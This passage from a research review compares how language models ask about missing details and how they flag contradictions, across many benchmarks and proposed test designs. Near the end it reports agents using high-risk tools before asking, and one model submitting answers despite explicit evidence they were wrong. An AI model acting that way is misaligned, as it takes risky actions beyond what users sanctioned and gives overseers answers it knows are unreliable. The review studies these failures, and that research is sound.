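ClarifyCoder, by Wu and colleagues, trained a model on actual contradictions, but on missing information at the same time. The researchers used Gemini to write incomplete, inconsistent and ambiguous versions of each of 10,000 programming problems, with clarifying questions for each. They then fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder, again a model with about 7 billion parameters, to imitate those questions, without using rewards or dialogue.

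They tested it on a revised version of Wu and Fard's 164 damaged coding problems:

| Fault | Asked, before training | Asked, after training | Asked a good question, before | Asked a good question, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 51.2% | 76.2% | 47.0% | 67.1% |
| Contradiction | 1.8% | 48.8% | 1.2% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguity | 15.2% | 62.8% | 13.4% | 49.4% |

The model questioned 3 of the 164 contradictory problems before training and 80 afterwards. Examples were therefore enough to make a model this size question contradictions more often. Because the training set contained roughly equal numbers of all three faults, the results don't show whether examples of one fault would have helped with another.

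The results suggest that training did more than make the model generally readier to ask. If training had only lowered a single threshold shared by all faults, we should calculate the same fall in that threshold from either type of problem. Instead, the fall is about 0.7 standard deviations when calculated from the missing-information problems and 2.1 when calculated from the contradictory ones. So the model became either better at detecting contradictions or readier to question contradictions in particular. To tell which, we would need to know how often it asks questions about problems without faults under the same prompt.

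Wu and colleagues report that the model solved 75% of the original, clean coding problems after training, compared with 74% before. This suggests that it hadn't learned to question everything, provided the prompt gave it the option of asking, which isn't certain. The best-performing versions were trained only on faulty problems, which is some reason for concern. When 80% of the training data consisted of clean problems instead, the model questioned 43% of the faulty test problems rather than 57%, still well above the untrained model's 24%.

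Asking more didn't lead to better programs. Even with answers to its questions, the trained model solved 32% of the problems with missing information, the same as before training. On contradictory problems its success rate fell from 67% to 36%. The untrained model had usually followed the correct description and ignored the false example, which works well on this test. The training examples ended with a question, so the model learned to ask without ever being shown how to use the reply.

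### When training includes clean requests

Two projects trained models on both clean and faulty problems, which discourages the models from objecting to everything. One focused on missing information and the other on problems with no solution.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, trained models on mathematics problems, about 30% of which lacked something needed for a unique answer. If a request to price 18 metres of fence omits the price per metre, their scheme gives 1 point for asking for it, 0.6 for answering "18 times the price per metre", and 0.3 for declining to answer. It deducts 0.3 for stating an assumed price and 1 for silently making one up. This training raised Qwen3-8B's score on their test of faulty problems, which uses a similar scale, from 22.8 to 51.7 out of 100. Training on complete problems alone, with rewards only for correct answers, lowered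 the score to 8.7.

In smaller training runs, raising the proportion of faulty problems in training from 10% to 30% improved the score on faulty problems from 28 to 44 and reduced accuracy on clean school mathematics only from 92% to 90%. Raising it to 50% improved the score to 53 but reduced accuracy on the clean problems to 82%. The benchmark includes both missing and some conflicting premises, but Tong and colleagues give no separate score for the conflicting ones. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026), which also trains models to stop and ask about missing premises, leaves inconsistency to future work.

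For contradictions, *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 637 training problems, 289 of them impossible. Most of the impossible problems were puzzles, such as a maze with no route to the exit, and the rest were competition mathematics problems with a contradiction added. No result fits any of these 289 problems, so they are inconsistent by the empty-set definition. A model earned 1 point for correctly labelling a problem unsolvable and lost half a point for labelling a solvable one that way.

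After training, Qwen3-4B identified 87.5% of the impossible problems, up from 38.8%, and solved 69.4% of the solvable ones, up from 43.4%. If it had merely learned to object more, it would have done worse on the solvable problems. Some of the improvement came from practice at the puzzles, but a comparison between shorter training runs controls for that. Adding impossible problems and the penalty to training on solvable problems raised detection from 62.6% to 81.5% and accuracy on solvable problems from 57.7% to 62.6%. This is much better evidence of improved discrimination than AskBench provides.

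Detection improved less on the mathematics problems, which are closest to what a user might type, rising from 14.8% to 40.4%. A model can establish that a maze has no exit by searching it, but it may never check for the contradiction in a word problem. Peng and colleagues report no test on missing information, so we don't know whether practice on impossible problems would have made the model ask for a missing price.

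The effects of training only on clean problems hint at a habit that affects both skills. Tong and colleagues found that such training lowered Qwen3-8B's score on missing premises. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters identified 34.6% of impossible problems before this kind of training and 4.1% after it. A model rewarded only for answers may learn to answer every problem, whatever its fault. However, the same kind of training raised Qwen3-4B's detection of impossible problems from 38.8% to 62.6%, so the effect varies between models.

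### Mentioning contradictions in the prompt

Prompts can change what a model does without changing what it has learned. Somasekharan and colleagues compared two prompts for Gemini 2.5 Pro on SciConvBench. The guided prompt, which they used for their main results, tells the model to act as a requirements analyst, find critical missing information, check for contradictions and not "blindly accept" an impossible request. The unguided prompt doesn't mention missing information or contradictions, but it still tells the model to ask whatever it would naturally ask before starting, one question at a time, and forbids it to solve the task.

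Guidance helped mainly with contradictions. The rate of grounded resolution rose by 18 percentage points in fluid mechanics and 11 in materials science, with smaller gains in solid mechanics and differential equations. For missing information, guidance helped in fluid mechanics, but the unguided prompt did as well or better in the other three fields.

Somasekharan and colleagues suggest that strong models already ask about missing details with little prompting. The wording of the unguided prompt supports this, because it invites models to ask questions, which includes asking for missing details, but nothing in it suggests telling users that their request is impossible.

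This is some evidence that models differ in how readily they raise each fault. The same added instructions covered both faults but mostly changed one, which we wouldn't expect if both depended on a single skill with a single threshold. Still, as with the direct questions in ConInstruct, the reminder may have helped the model notice conflicts as well as mention them. The gains in two fields may be small only because the guided model already resolved 92% of contradictions in solid mechanics and 86% in differential equations.

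The comparison covers only Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.2 did worse than Gemini on contradictions, and unguided results for GPT-5.2 would show whether the reminder helped it less or whether it was already worse without the reminder.

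## Longer conversations, agents and assistants in use

Most of the experiments so far altered a single prompt and tested models that companies have since replaced. In ordinary use, missing information or a contradiction may become apparent only after an agent has started work, or a user may contradict something they said earlier in the conversation. Mistakes also do more harm, because an agent can change a database based on a wrong guess before anyone corrects it.

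At least one study has measured both skills in current models. One model handled missing information and contradictions almost perfectly, and the other eight are hard to rank.

### Agents that face both faults

*EA-Bench* (Wan, Xu and Zhao, 2026) adapts 63 office tasks so that information is missing, redundant or conflicting. A conflict counts only if nothing available to the agent settles which statement is right, so the agent has to ask. GPT-5.5 plays the user and reveals only the facts an agent requests. Nine models also attempted a version of every task without these problems.

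The table shows the average number of facts each model requested in the easier tasks. A model that asked about every planted fault and nothing else would score 1, 1 and 2.

| Model | One gap | One conflict | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| HY4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
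| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Astra, an OpenAI model, kept this up with three or four faults of either kind and requested only 0.2 facts on clean tasks. Astra's results show that a model can be very good at both skills, which every hypothesis allows. The correlation between the first two columns is about 0.6 with Astra and about −0.1 without it, so among the other eight models, asking about gaps doesn't predict asking about conflicts. The figures are rounded and the differences are small, so a weak relationship could still exist.

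GPT-5.5 did better than Gemini 3.5 Flash on tasks with conflicts, passing 71% against 49%, but worse on tasks with gaps, passing 56% against 67%. The pattern was the opposite in SciConvBench, where an older GPT model led on gaps and an older Gemini model led on contradictions. If each company's training gave its models a lasting strength in one of the skills, we would expect the same pattern in both comparisons.

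The reversal is also weaker evidence than SciConvBench's. The percentages are consistent with 45 tasks with gaps and 41 with conflicts, which would make Gemini's lead on gaps only five tasks, about one standard error. Roughly a quarter of Gemini's passes across all the easier tasks were unconfirmed guesses. GPT-5.5's lead on conflicts would be nine tasks, about two standard errors. When a task contained three conflicts, GPT-5.5 requested 2.3 facts and Gemini 0.6, which also supports GPT-5.5's lead.

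Unlike SciConvBench, EA-Bench includes clean requests, and neither model asked for anything on them. So a habit of asking regardless of the request can't explain the difference. The models could still have different thresholds, with one needing more evidence than the other before it mentions a conflict.

In Wu and Fard's study, ChatGPT asked less often when a coding problem had both a gap and a contradiction than when it had only a gap. Similarly, four models in EA-Bench requested fewer facts when a task had both faults than when it had only a conflict. Perhaps one fault distracts a model from the other. But EA-Bench didn't use the same set of tasks for both conditions, so the faults in the combined tasks may just be harder to notice.

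On the harder tasks, which involve databases and long documents, eight of the nine models never asked for anything under any condition. Most of them also did badly with complete instructions, so they may never have reached the point where the fault in the instructions mattered.

Other agent tests contain both kinds of fault but are less useful for comparing the two skills. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) tests missing information and contradictory constraints separately, but an agent can pass the first test by either asking or refusing the task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 1,131 planted faults in 300 software and database tasks (42% missing information, 36% ambiguities and 22% contradictions), but its main scores pool all three types. GPT-5.5 did best of ten models, completing 29% of the tasks within three attempts when it had to decide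 what to ask.

The boundaries between the pooled categories are also loose. One of the examples of ambiguity is a contradiction by the definitions used here, because its requirements are that a change to a default country must update the display and that the program should ignore such changes.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for asking useful questions. Training on database tasks improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Both sets of tasks contained all three faults, so this result can't show whether training on missing information helps with contradictions.

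### Missing information is not one thing

*AM-Bench* contains no contradictions, but it shows how much one kind of missing information can differ from another. Each of its 48 tasks has versions that lack a goal, some context (such as which data source to use) or a constraint (such as a ban on opening certain files). Five models attempted them in each of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages the input it receives.

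The agents received no replies to their questions. To estimate how much replies would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the average result for the clean version of the task. This raised overall success by 24 percentage points for missing goals, 10 for missing context and 3 for missing constraints.

Agents succeeded on 76.5% of clean runs, and runs that stopped to ask had usually not succeeded. The gains therefore imply that agents asked in just under a third of runs with a missing goal, about an eighth with missing context, and only about one in 25 with a missing constraint. Asking rates varied about eightfold across types of missing information alone, more than the fivefold difference between gaps and contradictions for ChatGPT in Wu and Fard's study.

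The rate for constraints is low partly because missing constraints are hard to detect. An agent can detect that a request names no result to produce, but little in the request suggests a ban that nobody mentioned. The same models would therefore appear good at asking for missing information on a benchmark of missing goals and very poor at it on a benchmark of missing constraints.

How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness, the software around the model, than on the model itself. Agents asked in 27% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 9–11% with the other three, averaged over the altered versions. A difference between two companies' assistants may therefore come from their harnesses.

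Some gaps are also invisible at the start. An agent may have to explore the database and its documentation to discover that "quick pit stops" is not defined anywhere. When Trinh and colleagues took away Claude Opus 4.6's tools for inspecting these, leaving it with only the task description and the option to ask, the share of planted faults it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, many of which are visible in the description itself.

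In ordinary conversation, too, how often models ask depends on what is missing. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 1,020 requests that needed clarification. On average, the models asked for clarification on 96% of requests with a vague goal ("Help me write a report"), 81% of those that lacked a time and 64% of those that lacked a place. They asked on 82% of requests with incompatible goals, such as a summary of *War and Peace* that omits nothing. So contradictions can look easier or harder than gaps, depending on which gaps we compare them with.

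### Users who contradict themselves

Luo and colleagues also tested what the model does after its first clarifying question, using simulated users who reply in one of six ways. A vague user might say "Sort of, I guess", and a contradictory one might say "It's urgent. No rush actually." The model should ask again after either of these replies, but answer after a precise one.

| Model | Asked again after a vague reply | Asked again after a contradictory reply | Asked again after a precise reply |
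|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.5% | 97.4% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.8% | 91.9% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 82.0% | 30.8% |
| o3 | 73.3% | 68.1% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 67.7% | 72.5% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.5% | 42.4% | 3.4% |

The first two columns have a correlation of 0.96 across all ten models, but much of it comes from how readily models ask anything, so it supports a single skill less strongly than it seems to. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked again after nearly every vague reply and the smaller Qwen model after about a third, but Gemini also questioned half of the precise replies and Qwen almost none. In the threshold model, the separation between vague and precise replies is about 1.7 for Gemini and 1.5 for Qwen, so the two models were almost equally good at telling vague replies from precise ones.

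The contradictory replies are also a poor test of noticing contradictions. A user who says that a job is urgent and then that there is no rush still hasn't given a deadline. A model can ask again because the deadline is missing, without detecting that the two statements conflict. Luo and colleagues score only whether the model asks or answers here, so they can't tell whether it detected the contradiction or only the missing deadline.

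That differs from a contradiction in the first request, where the user may believe they have given all the necessary information. It also differs from a case where the user gives a clear deadline and changes it ten messages later. The model would then have to compare the new message with one it had already accepted, and these dialogues are too short to test that.

Luo and colleagues report that models get worse as conversations go on. This is true of the smaller Qwen model, whose accuracy falls from 87% on the first request to 51% after one reply and 21% after two. For some other models, the decline is largely a result of how the test changes from turn to turn. At the first turn, the right action is always to ask. At the second, it is to answer for two of the six user types, and those two have no third turn. If asking is always right again at the third turn, a model that asked every time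 would score 100%, 67% and 100%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89%, 64% and 80%, which looks much more like a habit of asking than growing confusion.

Some of the published scores are also hard to reconcile. Llama 3.1 8B averages 71% across the six user types but scores 53%, 38% and 22% at the three turns. No average of those three scores can reach 71%, so the two sets of results must come from different scoring or different dialogues.

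### Acting before asking

An agent that doesn't ask may do something it can't undo. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared missing or unclear parameters, such as the date by which to filter a list of orders, with false premises. Seven models worked either directly on operating systems and databases, which they could inspect, or through online services whose workings they couldn't see.

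When agents couldn't ask questions, which fault did more harm depended on the setting. On operating systems and databases, faulty parameters cut success by an average of 50% relative to clean tasks, and false premises cut it by 41%. With online services, the figures were 20% and 34%.

Letting agents ask questions raised their success on operating-system and database tasks by 19 percentage points when parameters were faulty and by 10 when premises were false. These figures cover six models and exclude GPT-5.2, because its scores without questions differ between two of the paper's tables. Asking may have helped more with faulty parameters partly because a user can supply a missing date immediately, whereas an agent that learns a file doesn't exist still has to find another way to do the job.

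Asking more doesn't always help, even when the user's request is faulty. With online services, agents were less successful overall when they had the option to ask. Bao and colleagues found that some agents stopped following the strict format the services require once they could also write questions, and others gave up when a service returned a confusing message.

The safety results show no such difference between the faults. In tasks with high-risk tools, agents used one before asking in over 70% of cases, both when parameters were faulty and when a premise was false. If agents were much more likely to ask about gaps than to question false premises, we would expect the rate for faulty parameters to be lower. But these rates are averages over seven models, and opposite tendencies in two models could cancel out. Agents that never used the risky tool also counted as safe, even if they had missed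 the fault.

Agents sometimes notice a problem and carry on anyway. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 failures in which Claude Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong goal or made something up on a database task when it could have asked for help. In eight of them, it submitted its answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong.

### What people leave out of real requests

Tests with planted faults don't measure how often real users make mistakes. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, analyzed 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. The models they tested asked for clarification on fewer than 11% of those requests. Deciding which information is critical takes some judgement. For example, someone who asks for a laptop recommendation without giving a budget may rather see three suggestions at different prices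 than be asked a question.

They then built a test, VagueBench, by removing information from complete requests. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" becomes "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 10.8% of the vaguest requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 3.6%. Two people judged that nearly all the vague requests in a sample deserved a question, but they saw the complete versions alongside, which makes any omission look more important.

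A prompt encouraging questions raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-27B asked them from 2% to 47% on the vaguest requests, and from 2% to 43% on complete ones. Zhang and colleagues take the first increase as a sign that the model already had the ability and was suppressing it. But the model didn't get better at choosing when to ask, since the separation between vague and complete requests stayed at about 0.1.

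Training produced a different result. Zhang and colleagues rewarded the model for questions that recovered missing details and led to better answers. The trained model responded with a question to 91% of the vaguest requests and 5% of the complete ones, a separation of about 3. It may have learned partly to recognize very short requests, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it also asked a question in response to 88% of requests that were vague only about what the user wanted done and kept all the other details.

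VagueBench doesn't count contradictions in real requests, so we can't tell whether users contradict themselves almost as often as they leave things out or hardly ever do. This affects how we interpret a model's failure to point out a contradiction. If contradictions are much rarer than omissions, a larger share of the model's objections will be needless, and a company may reasonably train it to be more hesitant about objecting than about asking for details.

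Even the newest agents often ask the wrong questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested models that operate a computer for simulated users. On tasks that involved finding information, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Across all kinds of tasks, the models asked a total of 609 questions. Only 24% were about something the user had omitted, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. Some of that 53% were probably harmless requests for confirmation before an action.

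The answer to a good question can also introduce a new problem. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. The simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and every attempt failed. The agent needed to ask for the missing year and then object that the website had no data for the year the user gave.

### Claude models reject nonsense but rarely ask about gaps

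BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev, tests whether models object to questions that make no sense. According to Steel.dev, which publishes a leaderboard for it, the benchmark has 100 prompts in software, finance, law, medicine and physics, some of which refer to plausible-sounding frameworks that don't exist. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that Claude models began rejecting over 70% of such prompts in late 2025, and later over 90%, while GPT and Gemini models remained less likely to object.

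Claude's large lead on BullshitBench doesn't extend to asking about vague requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is among the top scorers on BullshitBench, but in VagueBench it asked for clarification on 8–9% of vague requests, not far from GPT-5.4's 2–11%. If Claude had a lower threshold for raising any problem, it should have led clearly on both tests. The two skills may be separate, but the same pattern could also appear if Anthropic trained its models to challenge nonsense but not to ask for details.

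It is thin evidence for either, and BullshitBench has problems of its own:

- An invented framework is a false premise, which needn't contradict anything else in the prompt.
- Every prompt is nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks.
- A good score requires a clear objection as well as detection. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique, argues that the benchmark mixes the ability to detect nonsense with a style of reply, and heavily rewards models that plainly refuse to engage.
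- Three models grade the answers, and one of them is Claude Sonnet 4.6. They agree roughly 80% of the time, according to Arena, another site that hosts the benchmark.

The seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested on VagueBench all asked about missing details so rarely that the benchmark could show little difference between them. Claude might be considerably better than GPT at noticing missing details and still get a similar result if both rarely mention them.

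## Test designs that could tell the two apart

Claude's scores on BullshitBench and VagueBench are hard to compare because the two tests use different requests and different scoring rules. Most comparisons between asking about gaps and pointing out contradictions have this problem. A better test would put gaps and contradictions into the same requests, score both under the same rules, and include clean requests to measure how often each model objects without cause. Researchers have built most of these parts, but no benchmark described so far combines them.

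### Four versions of one request

The garden request would need four versions:

| Version | What the user writes | What the model should raise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 m by 5 m, area 20 m², fencing at £10 a metre | Nothing (the cost is £180) |
| Missing | 4 m by 5 m, area 20 m², no price | The price |
| Contradictory | 4 m by 5 m, area 24 m², fencing at £10 a metre | 4 m by 5 m gives 20 m², not 24 m² |
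| Both | 4 m by 5 m, area 24 m², no price | The price and the area |

The clean version includes the true area so that the contradictory version differs from it by only one number. If the clean version left the area out, the contradictory one would be a sentence longer, and a model could identify the fault from length alone.

All four versions also need the same knowledge of gardens and fences. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to test whether models know when to act. One set of questions asks whether it is wise to use each of two tools, a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier, in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. The facts about the tools stay the same, but the right answer depends on the room, so a model that always answers yes for the humidifier gets half of the humidifier questions wrong.

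When a task has a computable answer, a program can count the results that fit each version of the task. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) did part of this for 30 pairs of valid and impossible mechanics problems. Two independent solvers verified the answers and showed that each flawed problem was physically impossible. Three recent models, not warned that a problem might be flawed, failed to reject the flawed version in 12 of 90 replies.

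The version with both faults shows whether one fault makes the model less likely to raise the other. HumanEvalComm includes such a version for only 34 of its 164 problems, so a new test should include one for every task. Suppose a model asks about the missing price 60% of the time and points out the impossible area 50% of the time when each is the only fault. If neither fault affects whether the model raises the other, it should raise both in 30% of the combined requests and at least one in 80%. If it raises both much less often than that, this would suggest that finding one fault stops the model from looking for another.

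### Making the faults comparable

Comparing the missing price with the impossible area is unfair, because the calculation uses the price but not the area. A model that asks about the price and ignores the area may only raise problems that stop it from doing the calculation.

A fairer design would swap which detail is missing and which is contradictory. In half of the tasks, the user would leave out the price and give two different lengths for the same side. In the other half, the user would leave out the length and give two different prices. Each detail would then be missing as often as it is contradictory, so any difference in importance between prices and lengths would cancel out.

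The number of faults must match too, which it doesn't in SciConvBench. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a good method for creating missing-information tasks in *ClarifyCodeBench*. They deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 complete programming tasks and made no other changes to the text. For each detail, they wrote one question that the deleted text answered. Two annotators checked that the result still read naturally, that nobody could reliably infer the detail from what remained, and that the answers restored the original task. The equivalent for contradictions is to change one value and keep the original as the answer.

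Their results also show that comparing scores on tasks with different numbers of faults can be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the right question in 27% of tasks with one gap, but asked both right questions in only 8% of tasks with two. A model that found each gap independently 27% of the time would find both about 7% of the time (0.27 × 0.27). So a second gap doesn't seem to have made the first any harder to find, at least for this model, although Fang and colleagues describe the drop as a sharp decline in performance.

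Distance in the text is harder to match, because two conflicting prices can be side by side or several pages apart, while a missing price has no position in the text. Test designers can at best vary the distance between conflicting statements and report the results for each distance separately.

Test designers need a pilot study to make requests with gaps and requests with contradictions equally easy to complete without asking questions. People, or models that won't take part in the main test, could try this with both kinds. If they reach the intended result in 40% of the requests with gaps and 80% of those with contradictions, the contradictions are too easy to work around, and the designers should replace some of them.

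### Counting a fault as found

A model should get credit for detecting missing information only if it names the missing detail, and for detecting a contradiction only if it names the conflicting statements. If the price is missing, "Could you tell me more about the project?" gets no credit. "Are you sure about the area?" also gets none, because it doesn't tell the user what the area conflicts with. This rule also stops a model from scoring well by calling every fault "missing information", as models did in *RefusalBench*.

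Software can handle part of the scoring. In *MIRA-Math* (2026), the program that generates each problem also lists the missing facts. Each time the tested model asks for information, a second language model that holds these facts must either supply one or decline, so the exchange records what each question obtained. Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o to match each question against the annotated questions, by majority of three votes. Its agreement with human labels reached a kappa of 0.89, far above the 0.14 to 0.19 for explicit flagging of contradictions in SciConvBench. Matching a question to a known answer is probably easier for a judge than deciding whether a model raised a problem clearly enough in a conversation.

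The judge should apply the naming rule to whatever the model writes. The prompt should not ask for a diagnosis, because asking can change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. When Yang and Wang retested four models and asked them to name and explain any defect, three rejected significantly more of the flawed problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones.

The score should also cover all the faulty requests, including those where the model asked nothing. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search the web. Qwen3.6-Max had the highest share of accurate clarifying questions, 94.7%, but it asked only 0.07 questions per task, or about 15 over the whole test, and probably asked only in the most obvious cases.

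### Separating discrimination from asking tendency

The "separation" and "threshold" in earlier sections come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. The usual name for the separation is d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty requests in which the model raises a fault, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean requests in which it does so. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A separate measure, c, describes the model's threshold for objecting and equals minus half the sum of z(hit rate) and z(false-alarm rate). It is negative when the model objects readily and positive when it tends to hold back.

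| Model | Faulty requests questioned | Clean requests questioned | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| B | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |

Model A finds far more faults, but model B has a slightly higher d′, which measures how well a model tells faulty requests from clean ones. With 100 faulty and 100 clean requests, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.2, so the gap of 0.19 could easily be luck.

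Dong and colleagues found a real pair like this. Two models had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to use a software tool. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. A developer would need to get the first model to use the tool more often and the second to use it less.

The four-version design gives each model a sensitivity score (d′) and a response bias score (c) for gaps, and another pair for contradictions. The false alarms for both pairs come from the same clean requests. Asking for a detail the user has already given is a false alarm for gaps, and claiming a conflict where there is none is a false alarm for contradictions.

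If the naming rule requires the exact detail for a hit, but any needless question counts as a false alarm, d′ will be too low for models that notice faults but describe them vaguely. It is safer to calculate d′ from whether the model raised any fault of the right kind, and to report separately how often it named the planted fault.

The theory assumes that making a model more likely to object changes its threshold but not d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this by changing how readily models gave one answer. In 14 comparisons where the rates were not already at an extreme, the threshold moved reliably every time, while d′ moved reliably in only three and by small amounts. The assumption therefore holds closely enough for most purposes. The threshold depended on the prompt as well as the model, so reporting a model's threshold makes little sense without giving the wording of the question.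 *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a study of refusals, likewise found that system prompts mainly changed the threshold.

Tests that use yes-or-no questions also need to swap what "yes" and "no" mean in some of them. When Dong and colleagues rephrased their questions so that "no" meant "act", they found that the apparent caution of four models was mostly a preference for the word "no". A test of faulty requests could ask "Is anything wrong with this request?" half the time and "Is this request ready to work on?" the other half.

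### What a question costs

How often a model should ask depends on how common faults are and how much a needless question annoys the user, and neither d′ nor c measures these. Suppose raising a real fault earns 1 point and asking a needless question loses 0.2. If half of 100 requests are faulty, model A scores 36 points and model B scores 24. If only five are faulty, model A scores −3.6 and model B scores 0.6. Model A is the better assistant in the first case and model B in the second, although neither model's skill has changed.

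In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this trade-off. Each request has several possible meanings, and the simulated user has one of them in mind. A model earns 1 point for settling on the right meaning. It loses points for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and for unhelpful behaviour such as asking about something that is already clear. Regret is the difference between the model's total score and the score of a reference planner, a program that has the list of possible meanings and uses it to choose its questions.

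GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both found the right meaning about 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 took 1.2 turns on average and earned 0.66 points, while Llama took 2.1 turns and earned 0.44. On a scale where 0 matches the planner and 1 is no better than the best immediate answer, Llama's regret was 0.97, so it gained almost nothing overall by asking questions. But a per-token penalty also penalises wordiness, and a fixed penalty per question would be easier to interpret in a test of asking.

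The benchmark covers only ambiguous requests, but its scoring could extend to contradictions. The three gardens that result from dropping one or another of the conflicting statements could serve as the possible meanings, just as three prices could when the price is missing. Results should report regret separately from d′, because regret measures how well a model's behaviour suits one set of penalties.

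### Three ways to measure each skill

A model's score also reflects the form of the test. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate the two, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure every trait with every method and then see which scores go together. Here the traits would be the two skills, and there would be three methods:

- In detection, the model says whether the request has a fault and what it is.
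- In free dialogue, the model receives the request as an ordinary task and can talk to a simulated user.
- In agent action, the model has tools and can ask, act or do both.

Testing both skills in three formats produces six scores per model and 15 correlations between pairs of scores. Six of the correlations are between scores for the same skill in different formats, such as gaps in detection and gaps in dialogue. Three are between different skills in the same format, and the other six are between scores that differ in both skill and format. The same-skill correlations should be clearly higher than this last group if there are two skills, and about equal to it if there is one. High correlations within each format would mean that the scores largely measure how well a model handles that kind of test.

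The last possibility is serious. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the idea to 53 models and 56 existing benchmarks. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. When they compared benchmarks that use a model judge with all the others, sharing a subject did not predict similar rankings. The evidence on missing information and contradictions could have the same problem, because ConInstruct tests for contradictions with a yes-or-no question and QuestBench tests for missing information with multiple choice.

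Desai and colleagues also tried a method that uses individual answers instead of total scores. They hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, once giving each model a single ability for both benchmarks and once giving it a separate ability for each. Separate abilities improved predictions most when one benchmark tested refusing harmful requests and the other tested not refusing harmless ones. But a single readiness to refuse would produce that result, because it raises one score and lowers the other. A test of faulty requests would have the same problem unless it first accounted for thresholds.

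The dialogue format needs rules for how the simulated user replies. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026) pairs each insufficient description with six kinds of reply, including partial, uncertain and conflicting ones. To compare the two skills, a test should take its main scores from full and honest replies, and use the harder replies as a separate check on how models use the answers they get. *AM-Bench* used GPT-5.5 to mark whether each agent run contained an explicit request for information, and its researchers audited the labels. A new test would also have to record what the agent asked about, and whether it asked before or after making a change it couldn't undo.

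Asking models how they would handle a faulty request can't replace testing how they handle one. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves don't match what they do.

### General ability and noise

Language models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Two unrelated skills could therefore appear closely linked because both improve with general ability.

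Suppose that finding gaps and finding contradictions each have a correlation of 0.8 with general ability and nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other will then be 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). If the observed correlation is instead 0.70, controlling for general ability reduces it to only about 0.17.

In the four-version design, success on the clean versions can serve as a control, because it shows how well a model handles the same tasks when nothing is wrong. A score from outside the test would be a useful second control. But adjusting for these scores can remove too much. If checking a request is simply part of being a capable model, the differences between models that remain after the adjustment will be mostly noise. A low correlation between the two adjusted scores would then not be evidence of two skills, so researchers should report the results both with and without the adjustment.

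Noise makes correlations look weaker than they are. The standard correction uses each score's reliability, which is the correlation to expect between two equally long versions of the same test:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

If two tests have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, a true correlation of 1 between the skills they measure appears as about 0.65. A researcher who forgot this could mistake two measurements of the same skill for measurements of two related skills. Doubling the number of tasks raises a reliability of 0.6 to 0.75. Dong and colleagues measured both discrimination and threshold with reliabilities above 0.9, using 1,880 short questions.

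### How many models the test needs

The five models in SciConvBench are far too few to estimate a correlation. The table shows how many independent models a study needs for an 80% chance of telling one correlation from another, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive.

| Correlations to tell apart | Reliability of the scores | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
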